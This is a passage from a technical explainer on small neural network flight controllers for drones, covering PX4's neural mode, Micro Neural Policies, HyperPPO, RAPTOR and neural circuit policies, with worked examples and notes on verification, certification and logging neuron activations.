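# Small neural network controllers for drone flight: how to interpret them and assure their safety

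## How a small neural network flies a drone

A neural network flight controller is a program that uses a trained neural network to turn measurements of a drone's motion into motor commands. The function that maps measurements or camera images to commands is called the policy. Most drones use older, simpler feedback formulas, which an engineer tunes by hand, and they fly well. Researchers use networks when a vehicle's aerodynamics are hard to describe with equations, or when they want one controller to work on many airframes.

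A neural network with a few thousand adjustable parameters can stabilise a quadcopter, and some research controllers use only a few dozen neurons, few enough for a person to plot and examine every one. This makes small controllers attractive to people who have to judge whether a drone is safe. Examining the network is not enough to judge safety, however, because the drone and its controller affect each other many times a second, and their combined behaviour is often not obvious from examining either alone.

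### The flight control loop

A quadcopter has four rotors fixed to its frame, and its flight computer can change only their speeds. Speeding up all four makes the drone climb. Speeding up the two on one side tilts the drone, which then accelerates sideways because part of its thrust points that way. Two of the rotors spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, so speeding up one pair while slowing the other turns the drone to face a different direction without changing the total lift. To move the drone two metres left, the controller has to convert that goal into commands for the four motors. It also has to keep correcting those commands, because a hovering quadcopter will not level itself after a gust tips it.

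Correcting the drone's flight requires knowing where it is and how it is moving. A gyroscope measures rotation, an accelerometer measures acceleration, and a barometer, satellite receiver or camera system gives height or position. Each sensor has limitations. For example, small accelerometer errors grow into large position errors within seconds, and satellite fixes arrive slowly and are noisy. A program called a state estimator combines the readings into one running estimate of position, velocity, attitude (which way the drone leans and points) and angular velocity (how fast it is rotating). PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, uses an extended Kalman filter for this. The filter predicts the next state from the gyroscope and accelerometer readings, then moves the prediction towards each new measurement. It moves the prediction further when the measurement's expected error is small.

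The controller subtracts the estimate from a target and computes a command from the difference, and the drone moves. The sensors then measure the new motion, and the cycle repeats. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, describe this as negative feedback. Engineers call the loop closed because each command changes the next input. A poor command may therefore do no harm, because the next one corrects it, or it may push the drone into a state where the next command is worse.

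The standard hand-tuned controller is the PID controller, whose command is a weighted sum of three terms:

command = K_P × error + K_I × (error added up over time) + K_D × (rate of change of error)

The proportional term reacts to the present error. The integral term grows for as long as an error persists, so it removes a steady offset, such as the sag that a heavy payload causes. The derivative term damps the motion. A P controller keeps only the first of these. As PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show, the autopilot stacks several such controllers in a cascade, each setting the target for the next:

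| Stage | What it compares | Method | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | target and estimated position | P | velocity command |
| Velocity | commanded and estimated velocity | PID | acceleration command |
| Conversion | nothing | geometry | attitude command and total thrust |
| Attitude | commanded and estimated attitude | P | angular-rate command |
| Angular rate | commanded and measured rotation | PID | torque command |
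| Control allocation | nothing | mixing | one command per motor |

If the position gain is 1 per second and the drone is 2 metres short of its target, the position stage commands a velocity of 2 m/s towards it. The velocity stage then commands the acceleration needed to reach that velocity, and the conversion stage calculates how far the drone must tilt. The inner stages have to react faster than the outer ones, and the angular-rate loop typically runs several hundred times a second.

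The cascade has a side benefit for safety. Every quantity passed between stages has a physical meaning, so an engineer can log and limit it. PX4 caps the velocity, acceleration and rate commands. A network that maps state directly to motor commands has no velocity command to log or cap, so an engineer who replaces the cascade with one has to impose those limits another way.

### What a neuron computes

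An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number (a weight), sums the products and one more number (a bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer's outputs are the commands. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters.

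The most common fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU neuron is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which neurons are on. Another common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which smoothly maps any total to a value between −1 and 1. This suits an output that must stay within an actuator's limits.

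A plain layered network has no memory, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in as inputs at the next time step, so its command can depend on what happened earlier. Neural circuit policies are small, sparsely wired recurrent networks. Memory can help a controller estimate a wind or payload that no sensor measures directly. It also complicates analysis, because the stored values become part of the state that an analyst has to track.

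### A two-neuron altitude controller

A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show all of this in arithmetic. Take a drone near hover that is z metres above its target height and is climbing at v metres per second; negative values mean that it is below the target or sinking. The two neurons compute

h1 = max(0, −2z − 3v)

h2 = max(0, 2z + 3v − 1)

and the output is a vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, positive upwards:

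a = h1 − h2

The controller acts ten times a second. At each step, z becomes z + 0.1v and v becomes v + 0.1a, with both updates using the values from before the step.

If the drone starts one metre too high and at rest, then z = 1 and v = 0. The first neuron's total is −2, so h1 = 0 and the neuron is off. The second neuron's total is 2 − 1 = 1, so h2 = 1 and the neuron is on. The output is a = 0 − 1 = −1, a downward acceleration of 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the height error is still 1 because v was zero when the step began, and the velocity is 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 m/s. This completes one cycle of the closed loop, and the network's next input is z = 1, v = −0.1.

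The network has nine parameters: two weights and a bias for each neuron, and weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of 0 at the output. It replaces the outer part of the cascade in one direction only, and the rest of the autopilot must still keep the drone level and deliver the acceleration. The model also leaves out wind, sensor noise, motor delay and thrust limits, all of which a real altitude controller would face.

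### How training sets the numbers

Engineers set the weights of a larger network with algorithms rather than by hand. They commonly use three families of methods, nearly always in simulation, where a crash damages no hardware.

Imitation learning records what an expert controller or pilot does in many states and adjusts the network's weights until its commands match the expert's. Reinforcement learning lets the network act by trial and error, scores the results with a reward, and adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely. Evolution strategies fly many randomly altered copies of the network in the simulator and move the weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

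Kessler and colleagues used behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, to control a centimetre-scale glider that is modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber and steers by shifting its centre of mass. They tuned a PID controller by hand, ran nine simulations with it, and recorded the glider's state and the PID command at 24 control steps in each. They then trained a small ReLU network on the resulting 216 examples. The network followed the target line much as the PID controller had, though less exactly. Even small errors matter because behaviour cloning trains the network to match the controller only in the recorded states, and a slight error will steer the glider into states that the recordings may not contain.

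Reinforcement learning needs no expert, but the reward is difficult to design. A policy rewarded only for closeness to the target may reach it with large, sudden motor changes, so practical rewards usually combine several competing terms.

### The neural mode in PX4

PX4 itself now offers an ordinary working case. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, wrote a module that runs a trained network on the flight controller's own microprocessor, with no second computer for the network. Their network replaces every stage in the table above, from position control to control allocation. It takes in 15 numbers, which PX4's *Neural Networks*, the module's documentation page, lists in order:

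- the position error along three axes (3 numbers)
- the first two rows of the rotation matrix that describes the drone's attitude (6)
- the linear velocity (3)
- the angular velocity (3)

Omitting the third row of the rotation matrix loses no information, because that row is the cross product of the other two. For a drone that is level and motionless at its target and aligned with the reference axes, the input is three zeros, then 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, then six more zeros.

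Two hidden layers follow, with 64 and 32 ReLU neurons, and then four outputs, one thrust setpoint per motor. Every neuron connects to everything in the layer before it, so the parameter count is:

- first hidden layer: 15 × 64 weights + 64 biases = 1,024
- second hidden layer: 64 × 32 weights + 32 biases = 2,080
- output layer: 32 × 4 weights + 4 biases = 132
- total: 3,236

The network's parameters would fill about 13 kilobytes if stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. On a 460 MHz processor, Hegre and colleagues measured about 93.4 microseconds for one pass through the network and 137.6 microseconds for the full cycle, including preparing the inputs and outputs. The autopilot runs the neural controller each time a new angular velocity arrives, which on their board is 650 times a second, or about once every 1,540 microseconds. The controller therefore uses about 9% of the available time.

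The code that converts the network's inputs and outputs is easy to overlook and belongs in any safety review. PX4 describes positions with axes that point north, east and down, whereas the training simulator, Aerial Gym, uses east, north and up. The module has to convert every input to the simulator's convention before the network runs, then rescale the physical forces the network outputs into PX4's normalised motor commands. A sign error in this code would crash the drone even if the network worked well.

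Hegre and colleagues trained the network with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Their reward had terms for errors in position and orientation, linear and angular velocity, the size of the commands, and how much the commands changed from earlier ones. To make the simulated drone resemble the real one, they weighed the real drone, estimated its inertia from a computer-aided design model, and calculated the thrust of its motors from their speed in hover.

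In the flight test, a 1.2 kg quadcopter took off under the standard PX4 controllers, switched to the network in mid-air, flew a square, and switched back to land. An external motion-capture system supplied its position, which is far more accurate than the position data a drone gets outdoors. Position and velocity were similar to those in simulation. The motor commands matched less well, which the paper attributes to poor estimates of how quickly the motors respond. The test is good evidence that a network of this size can run on standard hardware and fly a drone. It provides little evidence about how the network handles gusts, worn propellers or a faulty position fix, which the experiment was not designed to test. The network also has no memory and receives no accumulated error as input, so it has no counterpart to the integral term of a PID controller. A constant disturbance that training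 did not cover can therefore leave it with a constant offset.

The PX4 release notes for stable version 1.17 mark the module as experimental, and PX4's announcement of that version called it a "research and bench-testing path, not a replacement for the production controller". It appears as a separate flight mode, so a pilot can return to the classical controllers at any time. Users have to build it into their firmware themselves, and on many boards they must first remove other modules to free the roughly 50 kilobytes it needs. The included network suits one airframe, the X500 V2, and PX4 recommends training a new one for any other vehicle. Hegre and colleagues flew a different quadcopter, so their published results should not count as test evidence for the network that users download today.

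PX4's overview page, *Neural Network Control*, still marks both of the neural modules it covers as experimental. PX4 (2026) listed 1.17.0 as its latest stable release in May. The notes for the development branch now describe 1.18 as the current stable release, but the banner above them still lists it as the next one. The newer module, documented in PX4's *RAPTOR*, has 2,084 parameters and adapts to different quadcopters without retraining. Its developers have flown it on vehicles from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, but they advise first-time users to put the mode on a spring-loaded switch and try it for a split second at a time.

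### Explanation, verification and certification

The safety of such controllers raises three separate questions: why the network acted as it did, whether the drone stays within its limits, and whether an aviation authority accepts the evidence. People often confuse these questions, but each takes different work to answer, and a project can succeed at one and fail at the others.

In the altitude example, the command at z = 1, v = 0 can be explained completely. The first neuron was off, and 2z + 3v came to 2, which exceeds the second neuron's threshold of 1 by 1, so the command was −1. This explanation doesn't show whether the drone will settle, swing up and down or hit the ground, because those outcomes depend on many later steps, and the inputs to those steps depend on how the drone moves.

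Verification starts from a precise claim about the behaviour of the closed loop, such as "from any height error under 1 metre and any vertical speed under 0.5 m/s, the drone never strays more than 2 metres from its target", and tries to prove it or find a counterexample. The starting states and conditions that the claim covers form its operating region, and a proof guarantees nothing outside that region. Such a proof requires a model of the drone, but not an understanding of the network. The word "verified" can mislead because some tools check the network without a model of the drone. Kessler and colleagues distinguish tools that check a network in isolation, for instance that its output never changes too sharply when its input changes a little, from tools that check the network together with the equations of flight. A result of the first kind can be sound without establishing that the drone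 stays in the air.

For their own glider, they wanted to prove that from any starting state it would eventually come close to its target line and stay close. Neither of the two tools they used could prove this, because Marabou cannot handle differential equations and CORA cannot handle unlimited time. They had to split the claim into two weaker ones and simplify the flight equations before CORA could process them.

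To certify a drone, an authority considers the particular aircraft, its use and its operator, and decides under its rules whether the evidence is good enough. That evidence can include explanations and proofs, along with flight tests, software checks and plans for sensor failure. The authority also has to judge whether the model matches the aircraft, which no proof about the model can establish. Hegre and colleagues found a small mismatch in motor commands between simulator and drone. It did no visible harm on their square course, but a proof that relied on the simulator's motor response would have applied to a slightly different drone from the one they flew.

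## Choosing and training a network small enough to read

The designer of a neural flight controller determines much of its readability before training starts, by choosing what the network takes in, what it commands, whether it has memory, how densely its neurons connect, and whether it flies the drone alone or corrects a simpler controller. These choices also affect how large the network has to be and how well it flies. Published controllers range from networks with a single hidden layer of four neurons to camera networks of more than a megabyte.

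### The main design choices

The choice of inputs has the largest effect on a network's size. A state estimator condenses the sensor readings into a dozen or so numbers with physical units. A network that takes these as input needs few weights in its first layer, and a person can interpret each one, for instance as how strongly a neuron responds to a metre of height error. A camera network must extract what it needs from pixels. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation policy for the Crazyflie, a palm-sized research quadcopter. The policy takes in 64 × 64 event frames, which are images of where the brightness has changed, and outputs two numbers per step. With its weights rounded to 8 bits, the compiled program still fills 1.2 megabytes, while the parameters of PX4's network take up about 13 kilobytes.

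The network can command the four rotors directly, as PX4's does, or it can command total thrust and rotation rates and let a conventional PID loop control the motors. *REFLEX* (2026), a paper on recovery from collisions, cites earlier comparisons which found that thrust-and-rate commands transfer more reliably to a drone that differs from its model. They also let the engineer cap the commanded rotation rate. The safety case must then cover the PID loop as well, but engineers already know how to test one.

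Memory can help a network handle an unmeasured wind or payload, but it makes the network harder to read. A feedforward network has no memory, so one plot of command against input holds for the whole flight. A recurrent network's command also depends on its stored values, so it needs a separate plot for every combination of them.

In a densely wired network, each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer, so the number of weights grows with the product of the layers' widths. Sparse wiring leaves out most of those connections. Tracing a command back to its causes then takes fewer steps, but training has fewer weights to adjust.

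The designer can also keep a linear controller, whose command is a fixed weighted sum of the state, and train the network only to add a correction. Researchers call this a residual policy. The two-neuron altitude controller from the previous section has this form. Its output equals −s + c, where s is 2z + 3v and c is s limited to the range from 0 to 1. The −s part is a linear controller with gains of 2 and 3. The correction c never exceeds 1 m/s², and it cancels the linear command completely when s lies between 0 and 1. Residual policies are attractive to reviewers because someone who already understands the linear part has only the correction left to study.

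### Micro Neural Policies

Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, tested how small a network can become and still pass a safety check. They trained controllers for a cartpole, which is a cart that balances a pole, and for a quadcopter. The quadcopter network takes in 12 numbers, three each for position, attitude, linear velocity and angular velocity, and outputs the thrust of each rotor. In between are two hidden layers of tanh neurons, both 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons wide. The parameter count for the 8 × 8 version is:

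- first hidden layer: 12 × 8 weights + 8 biases = 104
- second hidden layer: 8 × 8 weights + 8 biases = 72
- output layer: 8 × 4 weights + 4 biases = 36
- total: 212

They trained every size at control rates of 50 and 100 Hz with four methods: an evolution strategy and a reinforcement learning algorithm, each with and without a linear baseline controller. The reinforcement learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and favours varied actions while exploring. They used a Lagrangian form of SAC, which penalises breaking safety limits and adjusts the penalty's weight during training.

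The evolution strategy works on whole simulated flights. It starts with a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of random disturbances. It flies the current network through all of them and keeps those with the worst results. It then draws a random change to the parameters, ζ, and flies two altered copies of the network, one with a small multiple of ζ added and one with the same amount subtracted. Each copy receives a score h, which is its total reward minus penalties for breaking limits. After many such pairs, the parameters θ move according to

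θ ← θ + (α/t) × Σ (h₊ − h₋) ζ

where α sets the step size and t is the number of copies. If adding ζ helped more than subtracting it, the parameters move in the direction of ζ, and otherwise they move the other way. Cao and colleagues argue that this suits fast control loops, because reinforcement learning struggles when consecutive states are almost identical, whereas the score of a whole flight doesn't depend on telling them apart.

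Once a network stays within the limits in all its training scenarios, the procedure tests it statistically on new random simulations. If the network fails any of them, the procedure adds the failures to the training set and restarts training. If it passes, the procedure enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the cycle until it can find no larger region that passes. The result is at least 99% confidence that no more than 1% of scenarios in the region break a limit or earn less than a stated reward. The limits require the drone to stay within 4 metres of its goal along each horizontal axis and to rotate more slowly than 2 radians per second about each axis. They allow it to tilt by up to 1.5 radians (86 degrees), so a drone almost on its side would still count as safe.

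These are the quadcopter results for the evolution strategy without a baseline:

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Check at 50 Hz | Check at 100 Hz | Flash memory | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 44 | failed | failed | 824 bytes | 19 µs |
| 4 × 4 | 92 | failed | passed | 1,028 bytes | 29 µs |
| 8 × 8 | 212 | passed | passed | 1,524 bytes | 52 µs |
| 16 × 16 | 548 | passed | passed | 2,868 bytes | 109 µs |
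| 32 × 32 | 1,604 | passed | passed | 7,096 bytes | 256 µs |

With the linear baseline added, all five sizes passed at both rates. No quadcopter policy trained by reinforcement learning passed at either rate, with or without the baseline.

The 2 × 2 network is too small, probably because it cannot independently make the four corrections a quadcopter needs near hover, to total thrust, roll, pitch and yaw. All four of its rotor commands depend on the same two activations in the last hidden layer. The linear baseline bypasses this bottleneck by acting on every rotor directly, which is consistent with the 2 × 2 policies passing when they had one. The last hidden layer needs at least four neurons to allow four independent corrections, and the 4 × 4 network, which has four, passed at one rate and failed at the other.

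Adding neurons beyond 8 × 8 helped little. Among the networks that passed, the larger ones tended to have smaller verified regions. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the training method, because random changes give a poorer estimate of the best direction when there are more parameters. The finding therefore doesn't show that large networks fly worse in general, but a designer who uses this method has no reason to start with 32 × 32.

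Networks of every size tested need very little computing time. Cao and colleagues timed them on a 128 MHz Nordic microcontroller, on a separate board from the drone's flight controller. Even the slowest network used about 2.6% of the 10 milliseconds available at 100 Hz. The time per pass varied by less than 25 nanoseconds, because the network performs the same multiplications whatever its input. This makes it easier to show that the controller never misses a deadline.

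### The flight test

For the real flights, Cao and colleagues used the best-scoring policy from each method that had produced a verified one. They left out reinforcement learning because it had produced none. The quadcopter had to fly to a series of waypoints inside a cage 4 metres square and 2.5 metres high. The pure network completed the course. The policies that combined a network with the linear baseline crashed at both 50 and 100 Hz, although they had passed every check in simulation and had larger verified regions on average than the pure networks.

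Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller, which they had calculated from an approximate model of the drone. The network had learned to correct this controller's behaviour in the simulator, but on the real drone the controller made errors that the network had not been trained to correct. A separate simulation supports this explanation. The manufacturer's detailed model of the drone differed less from the training model than the real drone did, and in it the baseline-plus-network policy outperformed the pure network. Flying the linear controller by itself would test the explanation more directly.

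The same weakness appeared in a milder form on the cartpole. The baseline-plus-network policies had also passed the check there, but on the real machine they oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and continuously at 100 Hz. The pure network balanced the pole at both rates.

The statistical claim was about the simulator, so the crash does not contradict it. Training and checking used random disturbances that averaged zero, with 5% noise on the sensor readings and 1% on the motor commands. Such noise prepares a controller poorly for a wrong thrust model, which pushes the drone the same way at every step. Anyone relying on such a check should therefore ask which persistent errors the scenarios included, such as a wrong mass or a weak motor, as well as how many scenarios there were. A designer who wants a linear baseline for its readability also has good reason to fly it alone first.

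The flight test covered only one quadcopter, indoors, and the paper doesn't state which network size flew. The test therefore isn't evidence that a 212-parameter network can fly a real drone, even though one passed the check.

### Small networks trained by reinforcement learning

Cao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally fails to learn under such tight size limits, but their comparison was uneven. Each reinforcement learning run had one million simulation steps, or about three hours on one processor core, while the evolution strategy could use up to 1,000 cores and sometimes needed more than ten hours for the quadcopter. The reinforcement learning policies did have an easier check, which covered only the safety limits and only the original region of starting states, but they still failed it. This shows that one algorithm failed with one reward and one training budget.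 Other groups have used reinforcement learning to train small networks that fly.

Hegde, Huang and Sukhatme (2023), in *HyperPPO*, flew a Crazyflie with a network that had one hidden layer of four neurons and set the rotor thrusts directly. Its weights came from a hypernetwork, a larger network that takes a description of an architecture as input and outputs all the weights for it. The search covered 2,800 architectures of up to four layers, each 4 to 256 neurons wide. The researchers trained the hypernetwork for 500 million simulation steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm also used for PX4's neural mode. They then looked for the smallest architecture that earned at least 80% of the best reward in simulation, and found the four-neuron one. Its reward was comparable to that of a conventionally trained network with two layers of 512 neurons.

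On the real drone, the four-neuron network followed a random smooth curve. Hegde and colleagues report high success rates but give no figure, so the flight shows that four neurons can be enough but not how reliable they are. The method also lets the designer see how performance changes with size across all the candidate networks, since one training run yields weights for each of them. That run took two to three times as long as ordinary PPO.

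The same paper offers some support for Cao and colleagues. Hegde and colleagues identified small networks of 32 or 64 neurons for four simulated walking and running tasks, then trained the same architectures with plain PPO. The hypernetwork's weights earned clearly more reward than the PPO-trained weights in three of the four tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, they averaged about 14,500, compared with about 8,000 for PPO. A small network may therefore be able to represent a good controller that ordinary training seldom finds, so a failed training run is weak evidence that the network is too small.

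Reward design can matter as much as network size. Before *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), members of the same group had trained dozens of networks that flew a racing drone well in simulation, but only one proved controllable on the real drone. The earlier reward added up several terms on very different scales, so a network could make up for jerky motor commands by doing well on another term. Mysore and colleagues instead scaled each term to between 0 and 1 and took the geometric mean, which falls toward zero if any term does. They also increased the inputs from 6 numbers to 13 by adding the current rotation rates and the last motor commands.

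Their network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, took up 12 kilobytes and ran about 730 times a second. It controlled only the drone's rotation, while a pilot flew. In test flights, its average error in rotation rate was 4.2 degrees per second, compared with 5.0 for a tuned PID controller. The drone drew an average of 5.9 amperes with the network and 8.1 with the PID controller. Two layers of 64 neurons are still a common choice. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses them with tanh neurons and trains each policy with PPO for six million steps.

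### RAPTOR: large teachers, small student

If a small network is hard to train directly, a designer can train large ones and teach the small one to imitate them. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) did this on a large scale in *RAPTOR* to produce the adaptive network that PX4 now offers as an experimental module.

The network takes in 22 numbers: position error, the full rotation matrix, linear velocity, angular velocity and its own last four motor commands. Its middle layer is a gated recurrent unit, which stores 16 numbers from one step to the next. At each step the unit computes a new candidate for every stored number, along with gates between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the old value to keep. The parameter count is:

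- input layer: 22 × 16 weights + 16 biases = 368
- recurrent layer: 1,536 weights + 112 other numbers = 1,648
- output layer: 16 × 4 weights + 4 biases = 68
- total: 2,084

That is about two-thirds the size of the memoryless network in PX4's neural mode.

In the first of two training stages, Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadcopters with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and maximum thrusts from 1.5 to 5 times their weight. They sampled related properties jointly, so that heavy drones also had long arms. They then used SAC to train a separate teacher network for each quadcopter. The teachers had more than three times as many parameters as the final network and received information that a real drone lacks, including the exact motor speeds and the force of the wind.

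In the second stage, the small network learned to match the teachers' commands without being told which quadcopter it was flying. A network trained by behaviour cloning can drift into states that are missing from its recorded data. To avoid this, Eschmann and colleagues let the small network fly the simulated drones itself after a short warm-up, computed what the teacher would have done in each state it reached, and trained it to reduce the difference. Training the teachers took about 34 hours on one laptop, and training the small network took another 1.9 hours.

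All 1,000 SAC runs used to train the teachers produced good policies, each with one million steps on a single core, so neither the algorithm nor the number of steps can alone explain why the baseline in Micro Neural Policies failed. But the teachers also had wider layers and a carefully tuned reward, and they didn't have to pass a statistical check, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the failure. Eschmann and colleagues also had trouble training the small recurrent network directly by reinforcement learning, and saw no sign that it was converging.

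The finished network flew ten real quadcopters without retraining, including one with a flexible frame, although every simulated frame had been rigid. On a figure-eight course with a 5.5-second lap, its typical position error was between 0.17 and 0.29 metres. For the Crazyflie it was 0.19 metres, only slightly more than the 0.17 metres of a network trained specifically for that drone. Outdoors, one quadcopter reached 10 m/s over the ground in winds that gusted to the same speed. The network also flew a drone fitted with a mix of propeller types, which its training had never included.

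Its memory also helped it adapt to constant loads. When the researchers rested a tool on top of a hovering drone, the drone had no lasting height error.

Some of the drones bobbed up and down at a low frequency. These drones received their velocity from an external motion-capture system, and Eschmann and colleagues suspected that the readings arrived late. They reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and greatly reduced it on the real drones by blending in accelerometer readings. The network infers the drone's properties from how its velocity responds to commands, so a late reading distorts its estimates of those properties as well as of the drone's motion. A safety review of an adaptive controller therefore needs to cover sensor timing as carefully as sensor accuracy.

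Eschmann and colleagues also examined what the 16 stored numbers represent. They ran 100 new simulated flights with each of the 1,000 training quadcopters and fitted a weighted sum of the stored numbers to the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio. On flight data not used in the fitting, the sum accounted for about 95% of the variation in the ratio, and its estimates improved as a flight went on. The network's memory therefore contains information about the ratio, although nobody trained the network to estimate it. The result doesn't show how the network uses this information to choose its commands.

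### Neural circuit policies

The gated recurrent unit is densely wired, so each stored number can influence all the others. Neural circuit policies (NCPs) also have memory, but their designers restrict the wiring so a person can follow a signal through the network. The idea comes from the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. An early version, *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), copied the circuit that makes the worm withdraw when tapped, and trained the connection strengths to control robots.

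The later NCPs keep the general plan of such a circuit but not its exact wiring. They have four layers:

- Sensory neurons bring in the inputs.
- Interneurons combine the sensory signals.
- Command neurons combine the interneurons' signals and also connect to one another, which gives this layer feedback.
- Motor neurons produce the commands.

Each neuron connects to only some of the neurons in the next layer. The designer chooses the number of connections, and an algorithm places them at random before training. Each connection has a sign that determines whether it excites or inhibits its target.

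The neurons differ from those in an ordinary network too. A ReLU or tanh neuron computes its activation afresh at every step. The activation x of an NCP neuron changes gradually, according to an equation that biologists use for the voltage across a cell membrane:

C × dx/dt = G × (L − x) + Σ wⱼSⱼ × (Eⱼ − x)

The first term on the right pulls x towards a resting value L with strength G. Each incoming connection j pulls x towards its own target value Eⱼ. The strength of that pull is wⱼSⱼ, where wⱼ is a trained weight and Sⱼ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron becomes more active. C sets how slowly x responds overall. Collecting the terms in x gives the neuron's time constant, which is roughly the time it takes to cover two-thirds of the distance to a new value:

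τ = C / (G + Σ wⱼSⱼ)

Researchers call these liquid time-constant neurons because the time constant depends on the inputs. For example, if C = 1, G = 1 and L = 0, and the neuron has one connection with weight 4 and target 1, then τ is 1 second while the sending neuron is silent, and x drifts towards 0. When the sending neuron is fully active, τ falls to 1/5 of a second and x moves towards 4/5. The neuron therefore responds to a signal five times faster than its activation decays after the signal ends. Every term pulls x towards L or one of the Eⱼ, so once x lies between the smallest and largest of these values, it cannot leave that range.

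*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes an NCP that kept a car in its lane. Its 19 control neurons and 253 connections, or synapses, linked 32 input features to the steering command. It had about a quarter of the 969 connections it would have had if every feature and every control neuron had connected to all 19 control neurons. Synced (2020), a technology news site, reported that this control network was 970 times sparser than one built from LSTM cells, a standard type of recurrent neuron.

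The researchers trained the system on recordings of people driving around Boston and tested it on a real car. Their comparison with LSTM cells showed that error on recorded data can be a poor guide to choosing a controller. According to *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, the LSTM network did best on the recorded drives but failed to drive properly when the researchers disturbed the camera images, while the NCP coped much better.

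MIT CSAIL's research announcement *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* reports Hasani's claim that the team could identify the role of every single cell in any driving decision. A serious objection to treating this as an explanation of the whole system is that the 32 features come from a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the camera image, rather than from sensors. The complete system has 75,000 trainable parameters. Each of the 253 synapses has about four (its weight, its target value and two that shape Sⱼ), so the part that people can read holds only about 1,000 of them.

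The developers replied that the convolutional network only extracts visual structure and has nothing to do with steering. But MIT CSAIL also says the two parts were trained together, and joint training does not enforce that division. One of the 32 features could already amount to "steer left", in which case the 19 neurons would do little more than pass the decision on. The team found that the system attends mainly to the kerbside and the horizon. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what the convolutional network does with the information from those areas.

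A drone controller that takes an estimated state as input largely avoids this problem. The state estimator can also fail, but engineers wrote its equations and can check its height estimate against a tape measure, whereas a learned feature has no such reference to check against.

### Why few neurons help but do not guarantee a readable network

A ReLU network with fewer neurons has fewer cases to read. Each neuron is either on or off, so every added neuron doubles the number of possible activation patterns, and within each pattern a feedforward network is a linear formula. The two-neuron altitude controller has four possible patterns, but only three can occur. h1 is on only when 2z + 3v is below 0, and h2 only when it is above 1, so they are never on together. Sixteen ReLU neurons allow up to 65,536 patterns, and the 96 in PX4's neural mode allow about 8 × 10²⁸, though most of these will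 never occur in flight. The tanh neurons in Micro Neural Policies have no off state, so their behaviour can't be divided into a list of linear cases.

Shrinking a network can make its individual neurons harder to describe. A wide first layer has room for one neuron that responds mainly to height and another that responds mainly to roll. In a 2 × 2 quadcopter network, the two first-layer neurons have to encode everything the controller uses from 12 measurements, so each becomes a weighted mixture of positions, angles and speeds. A reader can write down all 44 parameters and still be unable to summarise what either neuron does.

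Memory spreads information in a similar way. Eschmann and colleagues recovered the thrust-to-weight ratio from a weighted sum of all 16 numbers stored in their network. This can work even if no single number tracks the ratio, so a person who plots the 16 one at a time could miss it.

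## Recording and plotting what each neuron does

An engineer can record every neuron in a small controller throughout a flight, see what each one responds to, and then switch neurons off to find out what they do for the drone. A sensible order of work is:

1. Fly a set of chosen manoeuvres and log the state, every activation and the command at each time step.
2. Plot each activation against time and over the range of states.
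3. List the activation patterns that occur.
4. Measure how each activation varies with the commands. If the drone steers by camera, collect the frames that excite each neuron most.
5. Write down what each neuron seems to do and predict how the drone will fly without it.
6. Silence the neuron, or hold it at a fixed value, and fly again.

Plots and correlations only suggest what a neuron does. A neuron may be active during every right turn without causing any of them. Silencing it is the most direct way to test whether it contributes to the turns.

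### Choosing and logging the manoeuvres

A log covers only the states the drone visited, so the manoeuvres should span the operating region. They should also approach each target from both sides, with climbs and descents, and left and right turns.

The log should hold the network's inputs exactly as the network receives them, after any conversion of axes or units. The network in PX4's neural mode has 96 hidden neurons and runs 650 times a second, so storing every activation as a 32-bit number takes about 250 kilobytes per second, while storing only its 15 inputs takes 39 kilobytes per second. If the network has no memory, the inputs are enough, because the engineer can recompute the activations from them after landing. For a recurrent network, this works only if the log has no gaps and also includes the values the network had stored when logging began.

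These are excerpts from two simulated flights of the two-neuron altitude controller, one starting at rest a metre above the target and the other a metre below it:

| Start | Time (s) | Height error z (m) | Climb rate v (m/s) | h1 | h2 | Command (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m above | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| | 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.47 | −0.47 |
| | 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
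| | 2.5 | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| | 3.5 | 0.16 | −0.15 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| | 6.5 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 m below | 0.0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| | 0.6 | −0.80 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1.6 | −0.26 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
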